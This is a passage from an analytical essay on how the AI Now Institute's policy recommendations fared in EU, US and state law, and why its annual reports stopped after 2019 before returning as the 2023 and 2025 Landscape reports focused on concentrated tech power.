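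Europe's experience partly supports the old advice, though. Whittaker and colleagues had cited the regulation of aircraft and cars as a model, and the AI Act leaves both industries under their own laws. When the Commission writes new rules under those laws, it only has to take the Act's requirements into account. In 2026 the EU also moved machinery back under the machinery regulation. The Council of the EU's statement on the amending law, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a way to limit the Act where the rules for medical devices, toys or lifts already contain similar requirements.

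Cooley attributes the 2026 delay mainly to missing technical standards, without which companies could not show that they complied. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues had predicted that general AI standards would be hard to fit to each sector's needs. The delay is weak evidence for their prediction, because standards often take years to write and the EU was under pressure to lighten regulation generally. Despite these concessions, the EU kept its cross-sector law and its central office, so the demand still counts as ignored.

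### The other six demands

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to test them before sale, against measures chosen in advance. The AI Now 2017 Report also asked companies to publish their methods and results, which the Act does not generally require. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish summaries of some assessments, but those assessments concern catastrophic risks, while the 2017 recommendation was about bias and error.

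Since August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires something similar of generative AI developers. A summary is much less than the 2017 report's demand for standards that would track a dataset from its creation through all its later uses.

Idaho's 2019 law comes closest to meeting AI Now's demand on trade secrecy. It requires pretrial risk-assessment tools to be open to inspection and prevents their makers from invoking trade secrecy against a defendant who asks for the details. AI Now had wanted the same for all software sold to government.

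SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. It does not protect workers who organize or refuse to build something, whom AI Now had also wanted to protect.

The demand for truth in advertising did best. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC continued to bring such cases under the Trump administration. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had claimed 98 percent accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, when a test on general text gave 53 percent. In December 2025 the FTC set aside one of the 2024 orders, against the writing tool Rytr. That complaint concerned customers' ability to produce fake reviews with Rytr, so the reversal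 does not undermine the rule that companies must be able to support their claims about their AI.

The recommendations on facial recognition have the most mixed record. San Francisco banned its use by city agencies in May 2019, seven months before AI Now called for a general halt. Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020, and Portland also restricted private businesses. New Orleans banned police use in 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. Virginia effectively barred local police from using the technology in 2021, then allowed it a year later with an accuracy standard and a list of permitted purposes. It is hard to judge whether Virginia followed AI Now's recommendation, which asked for a halt only until "adequate regulations" were in place. Supporters of the 2022 law could argue that it met this condition, while AI Now's supporters could reply that the condition also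 required full study of the risks and that affected communities should have had the power to refuse.

The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious cases. Police normally need advance approval from a judge or an independent authority. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, or use by schools and employers, which AI Now had included in its proposed halt.

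### How much of this was AI Now's doing

AI Now had access to lawmakers. In her 2019 testimony, Whittaker cited the first three annual reports and repeated the 2018 demands on trade secrecy and whistleblowers almost word for word. Seven months later Whittaker (2020), in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, asked the House oversight committee to halt facial recognition in sensitive settings. Members of Congress introduced moratorium bills in 2020 and 2021, but neither passed. The hearings show that a founder could present her own reports to legislators, but they don't show that the reports changed the law.

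Pressure from other campaigners explains the HireVue decision at least as well as pressure from AI Now. EPIC filed a complaint about the company with the FTC on November 6, 2019, five weeks before AI Now called for a ban. When HireVue announced the change, EPIC (2021) pointed to its complaint and to the public outcry. AI Now contributed to that outcry, having criticized emotion software in hiring since 2018. But if the video really had stopped improving the scores, HireVue gave up little by dropping it, and modest pressure from anyone might have been enough.

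Credit for Microsoft's decision is just as hard to assign. Hill (2022), in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’*, referred to years of concern among activists and academics in general. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the privacy group Fight for the Future had campaigned earlier that year against Zoom's plans for emotion AI. Crawford worked at Microsoft Research and may have had a say in the company's discussions, but the reasons Microsoft gave were scientific doubt and the risk of misuse.

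The European ban can be traced more clearly to sources other than AI Now. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include it. That year the EU's two data protection bodies called for a wider prohibition, with exceptions for uses such as health and research, and the European Parliament later pressed for a ban during negotiations. The reasons given in the Act's preamble are the limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability of emotion software. These correspond to three of the four tests in the 2019 review by Barrett and her colleagues, which suggests that lawmakers drew on the psychologists' work, directly or through others. AI Now may have helped to publicize the scientific dispute, but the preamble contains no evidence of this.

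In June 2016, three months before AI Now asked in its first report for outside testing to be protected, the American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of researchers who wanted to test job sites with fictitious accounts. In 2020 a federal judge in that case ruled that breaking a website's terms of service would not make such research a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The impact assessment is the strongest evidence of AI Now's influence. The idea came from environmental law, and Selbst had already proposed something similar for policing, but AI Now turned it into a procedure that an agency could follow. Canada's questionnaire appeared within a year under the same name, Algorithmic Impact Assessment. By then members of Congress had also introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that would have required companies to assess their own systems. Even so, governments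 were most likely to leave out the public's part in the process, which mattered most to AI Now.

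## Why the yearly report stopped after 2019, and what followed

The AI Now Institute chose to stop the yearly report and gave its reasons at the time. In a short statement, *AI in 2020* (2020), it said it would not publish an annual report that year, "at least not right now". Its *Analysis* page dates the statement to December 16, 2020, about a year after the last report.

The yearly report stopped partly because it took a lot of energy, which the team thought might be unproductive to spend on a summary of 2020. The team also thought the crises of that year would not fit its traditional approach, which it called a "view from above". It questioned the role of research produced at "an elite university in the global north", and asked how such research could help movements whose concerns went well beyond technology. It planned to spend the time this freed working out how to do research in solidarity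 with the people AI harms most, and promised to credit everyone who worked on future publications, including operational staff.

The statement covers only 2020. AI Now does not seem to have explained why it published no yearly report in 2021 or 2022, so the reasons have to be inferred from what else was happening at the institute.

### What AI Now did from 2020 to 2022

AI Now kept publishing, mostly on single topics. *Regulating Biometrics* (Kak, 2020) collects essays on subjects such as live facial recognition by British police, the Red Cross's biometric policy and an Illinois privacy law. In August 2021 AI Now released a study of early laws and policies on governments' use of algorithms. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *How Policies Can Create Algorithmic Accountability*, AI Now's partners on the study were the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Open Government Partnership.

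"A New AI Lexicon" was the project furthest from a top-down view. This series of guest essays ran until December 2021. Each essay discussed a word or phrase such as "care", "surveillance" or "existential risk", and one had a Tamil title. The AI Now Institute's other output shrank. Its *Research* archive lists nine items for 2020, four for 2021 and three for 2022.

The institute was also losing people. Crawford became a research professor at the University of Southern California in March 2021, according to USC Annenberg, the university's communication school. She is not on AI Now's current staff list, but it is unclear when she left.

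In November 2021 the FTC announced that its chair, Lina Khan, had appointed three people from AI Now as senior advisers on AI. They were Whittaker, the institute's faculty director; Amba Kak, its director of global policy; and Sarah Myers West, a research scholar. Kak's term ended in 2022. Kak and Myers West now run AI Now, and Whittaker is its chief adviser.

AI Now has operated independently of NYU since mid-2022. It relies on foundations for funding and takes no corporate donations, including from technology companies. That policy removes one of the conflicts of interest that critics saw in its early years.

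### Which explanations fit the dates

| Possible explanation | Date | Which missing reports it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about the report's form and cost | December 2020 | 2020, by AI Now's own account; perhaps later ones |
| The pandemic | From early 2020 | Part of the background in 2020; weaker each year after |
| Preference for single-topic work | Before and during the gap | None by itself |
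| Crawford's new post | March 2021 | Perhaps 2021 and 2022 |
| Leaders' move to the FTC | November 2021 | Mainly 2022 |
| Separation from NYU | Mid-2022 | Perhaps 2022 |
| New focus on concentrated tech power | April 2023 | None |

The pandemic clearly affected the 2020 decision, since the team began its statement with that year's crises. But a broad review was still possible. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian nonprofit, was publishing its *State of AI Ethics Report* every quarter at the time (Viktorova, 2020).

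The FTC appointments explain the lack of a report in 2022 much better than in 2020 or 2021. The FTC announced them on November 19, 2021, eleven months after AI Now had called off the 2020 report. AI Now had published its last two reports in December, so most of the work on a long report for December 2021 would have been done before the announcement. AI Now had probably already decided against one. In 2022, three senior people spent much of the year in government while the institute was also setting itself up outside NYU.

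Single-topic work cannot by itself explain the gap, because AI Now had published such work alongside the annual reports. It released its impact assessment framework in 2018 and its shadow report on New York City in 2019, and it completed a broad review in both years.

The institute may also have changed how it hoped to influence policy. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe in 2025, Myers West recalled that getting technology's harms onto the front page of the New York Times was effective in 2018 because it changed how policymakers and chief executives behaved. She thought the media had since become too fragmented for this to work in the same way. A yearly report with a list of demands suits the older strategy. But Myers West was answering a question about coverage of technology executives, not explaining why the reports stopped, so her remark is only indirect evidence.

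AI Now probably stopped the yearly report in 2020 because it doubted that the report was worth the effort. The loss of its leaders then seems to have made a return unlikely until 2023.

### The 2023 report: one problem behind the others

AI Now returned to broad reviews on April 11, 2023, with the first of its Landscape reports, *AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*. Kak and Myers West (2023) organized it around one thesis, that the core problem with AI is the concentration of economic and political power in a few large companies. In 2018, AI Now had treated this concentration as only one cause among several.

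The argument starts from AI's need for data and computing power. Companies with huge numbers of users can collect more data on people's behavior than anyone else. Only a handful of companies own the computing infrastructure to build large models, so a start-up usually has to rent from a company that may also be its competitor. Kak and Myers West cited reports that Microsoft had threatened to restrict customers' access to Bing search data if they used it to build rivals to GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Microsoft was using. They also thought that talk of an AI race with China helped the largest companies by leading governments to see them as national assets and hesitate to restrain them.

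The thesis has been more accurate about start-ups' dependence on large companies than about who would own them. The AI Now Institute described AI start-ups as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" that were competing to be bought by a large company. OpenAI and Anthropic have since become leading AI companies without being bought, though both still need other companies' computing power.

Concentration also explains some harms better than others. A state agency in Arkansas cut Tammy Dobbs's home care using an algorithm that patients could not examine, and breaking up Google would not have restored it. Kak and Myers West defended their focus as a way to set priorities. They argued that large companies' business models spread to smaller ones and that governments increasingly run on the large companies' infrastructure.

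Four strategic priorities followed from the thesis:

1. Make companies show that they are not doing harm, instead of leaving regulators and the public to find it afterwards.
2. Connect separate areas of policy, because companies benefit when regulators work in isolation.
3. Notice when industry has taken over a policy idea and weakened it, and change strategy.
4. Look beyond legislation to other kinds of pressure, such as labor organizing.

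Kak and Myers West modeled the first priority on the regulation of finance, food and medicine. A drug company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it. They wanted AI companies to face a similar burden, with bright-line rules against some uses regardless of the evidence a company offered. One of these uses was emotion recognition. In 2019 AI Now had proposed banning it only in important decisions, but the institute now thought that nobody should deploy it at all.

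Kak and Myers West used Google's Privacy Sandbox to show why policy areas should be connected. Google presented it as a privacy measure, but they expected it to strengthen Google's own data collection while weakening competitors. A regulator looking only at privacy could miss the effect on competition. They cited Washington State's facial recognition law as an example of industry influence. It passed with Microsoft's support and required audits and consultation, whereas many advocates had wanted to ban police use. Their example of pressure outside legislation was the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, who had used shareholder proposals to seek a ban on Microsoft's sales of facial recognition to governments.

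The biggest addition to the earlier lists was competition policy. The 2023 report asked Congress to pass a package of antitrust bills and regulators to block mergers that add to a company's data advantage. Its authors' time at the FTC, which enforces competition law, probably contributed. AI Now wrote that its experience in government had "helped clarify the path for the work ahead".

Even with a single thesis, the executive summary has 26 points under seven areas for action, compared with 12 recommendations in 2019. But readers could now see from the thesis why the proposals belonged together.

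### From asking for audits to warning against them

Kak and Myers West also wanted advocates to abandon some popular policies that did little about the imbalance of power. They mainly objected to relying on audits, impact assessments and rules giving researchers access to company data. AI Now had itself helped to popularize some of these measures, calling for public auditing of agencies' systems in 2017 and for stronger auditing powers for regulators in 2018. Route Fifty's *Assessing the impact of algorithms* (2018) had presented AI Now's impact assessment framework to state and local officials as a practical tool.

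By 2023 the AI Now Institute had several objections to algorithmic audits. Nobody had agreed on what an audit should measure. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, required audits for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", which left auditors free to concentrate on whatever was least awkward for the company. The consulting firm Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, had said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template. In 2017 AI Now had treated missing standards as work for researchers, but it now doubted that anyone could write adequate ones for companies as large as Facebook.

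Another objection was that a law relying on outsiders to find harm leaves academics and community groups to investigate some of the richest companies in the world. Those companies can obstruct the investigations, as Meta did in August 2021 when it disabled the accounts of NYU researchers studying political advertising on Facebook.

The most fundamental objection was that an audit may test the wrong thing. Suppose an employer uses software to watch warehouse workers and rank them by speed. An auditor might find that it measures men and women equally accurately, and the company could then advertise the system as fair, though the auditor had not considered whether the employer should be watching everyone so closely. AI Now quoted Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who had argued that work on algorithmic fairness distracts from the question of whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly.

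AI Now also saw the industry's enthusiasm for auditing as a warning sign. Large technology companies were producing their own auditing tools, which they could treat as a routine business expense. One of its examples was an audit framework that Google researchers had released in January 2020. AI Now's own research archive lists the paper that described the framework, with a date three weeks after the last annual report.

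This was more a change of priorities than a complete reversal. AI Now still credited independent audits by researchers and journalists with bringing AI's harms to public attention. It approved of regulators' inspections for specific violations, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago. It wanted legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, reviving a request from 2016. It also accepted that audits could be useful alongside clear standards and outright bans, but it worried that legislators were passing audit requirements in place of those stronger measures.

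Washington's law supports that worry, but the EU's AI Act, passed a year after the 2023 report, contains both bans and testing requirements. Industry support is also weak evidence that a policy fails, since a company might support a useful rule because it can afford to comply.

A more serious problem with the alternative is that making companies prove their products are safe still requires audits, because someone has to check the proof. Drug regulation works partly because regulators can say what a trial should measure and have the staff to review it. If nobody knows how to audit a large platform for harm, the company cannot convincingly show that the platform is harmless. Bans avoid this problem, but they are only appropriate for products that nobody should sell.

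AI Now's chapter on the subject criticized impact assessments without discussing the institute's own framework, which had given the public a larger role than many later versions did. Readers again had to work out which of the old demands AI Now still supported.

### The 2025 report and the directors' view of the format

The second Landscape report, *Artificial Power*, came out on June 3, 2025. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) kept the focus on concentrated power and examined the arguments they thought protected it. On the podcast, Kak and Myers West described these as the hope that artificial general intelligence will solve problems such as climate change, the belief that the AI industry is too big to fail, the race with China, and the claim that regulation prevents innovation.

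Kak thought the "too big to fail" argument deserved more attention. Companies spend so much on AI that their failure would damage the wider economy, which gives governments a reason to support them. Kak thought companies spend this much partly to gain this protection. The next chapter, "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", argues that the same few companies will come out ahead whether or not AI becomes profitable. This claim is hard to test because it fits either outcome. The clearest evidence against it would be new companies displacing the old ones.

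Another chapter, on AI already in use, was meant to answer executives who tell policymakers that it is too early to regulate. Myers West said there was little good evidence that AI made workers more productive, and more evidence that employers used it to monitor them and pay them less. Her judgment about productivity dates from mid-2025, and AI systems have become far more capable since, but the point about monitoring and pay depends less on how good the technology is. As Kak pointed out, employers may lay people off because they expect AI to replace them, without waiting to see whether it can. The opening chapter ends with a manifesto of aims such as good jobs and shared prosperity, and the concluding chapter recommends starting from such aims and only then asking whether AI can help reach them.

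Kak said the series moved from "more implicit argument" to a much more explicit one. In the earlier reports, she said, the institute wanted to lead with evidence. In 2023 it decided to name concentrated tech power as the main challenge and to argue for that view openly. Her account somewhat exaggerates the contrast, since the 2018 report already had a central idea and the 2019 report called for a ban and a moratorium.

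Kak also said that the newer reports were not a "voice from above", echoing the 2020 statement. But they still survey the whole field, and in 2023 she and Myers West had promised "a bird's eye view". The way the institute consults people has changed more than the reports' scope. The 2025 report has three authors but names about 50 contributors, including grassroots organizers, technologists and policy specialists. Kak expected many of them to disagree with one another.

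AI Now's reports were still called annual after the yearly schedule ended. AIhub's *2023 landscape* (2023) announced the first Landscape report as AI Now's annual report, and the podcast's host, Alix Dunn, introduced the 2025 one as the seventh. Six broad reviews are known, from 2016, 2017, 2018, 2019, 2023 and 2025. Myers West dated the start of the series to 2017, and by that count there would be five.

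There is no sign of a 2026 edition. The AI Now Institute's *Research Archives* list the June 2025 report as the latest Landscape, followed by work on narrower subjects such as nuclear regulation, data centers and gig work in nursing. But the two Landscape reports were almost 26 months apart, so it is too early to conclude that the series has ended.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has kept its broad review going by making it an edited collection. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)* (Butalid and Wright, 2026), published that November, contains pieces by about 90 contributors, with a disclaimer that they do not necessarily reflect the institute's position. This format spreads the work and does not require everyone to agree on a thesis or a list of demands, but it also gives legislators no single set of proposals to adopt or reject. The institute has not kept to a regular schedule either,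 since at the quarterly pace of 2020 it would have passed eight volumes years ago.
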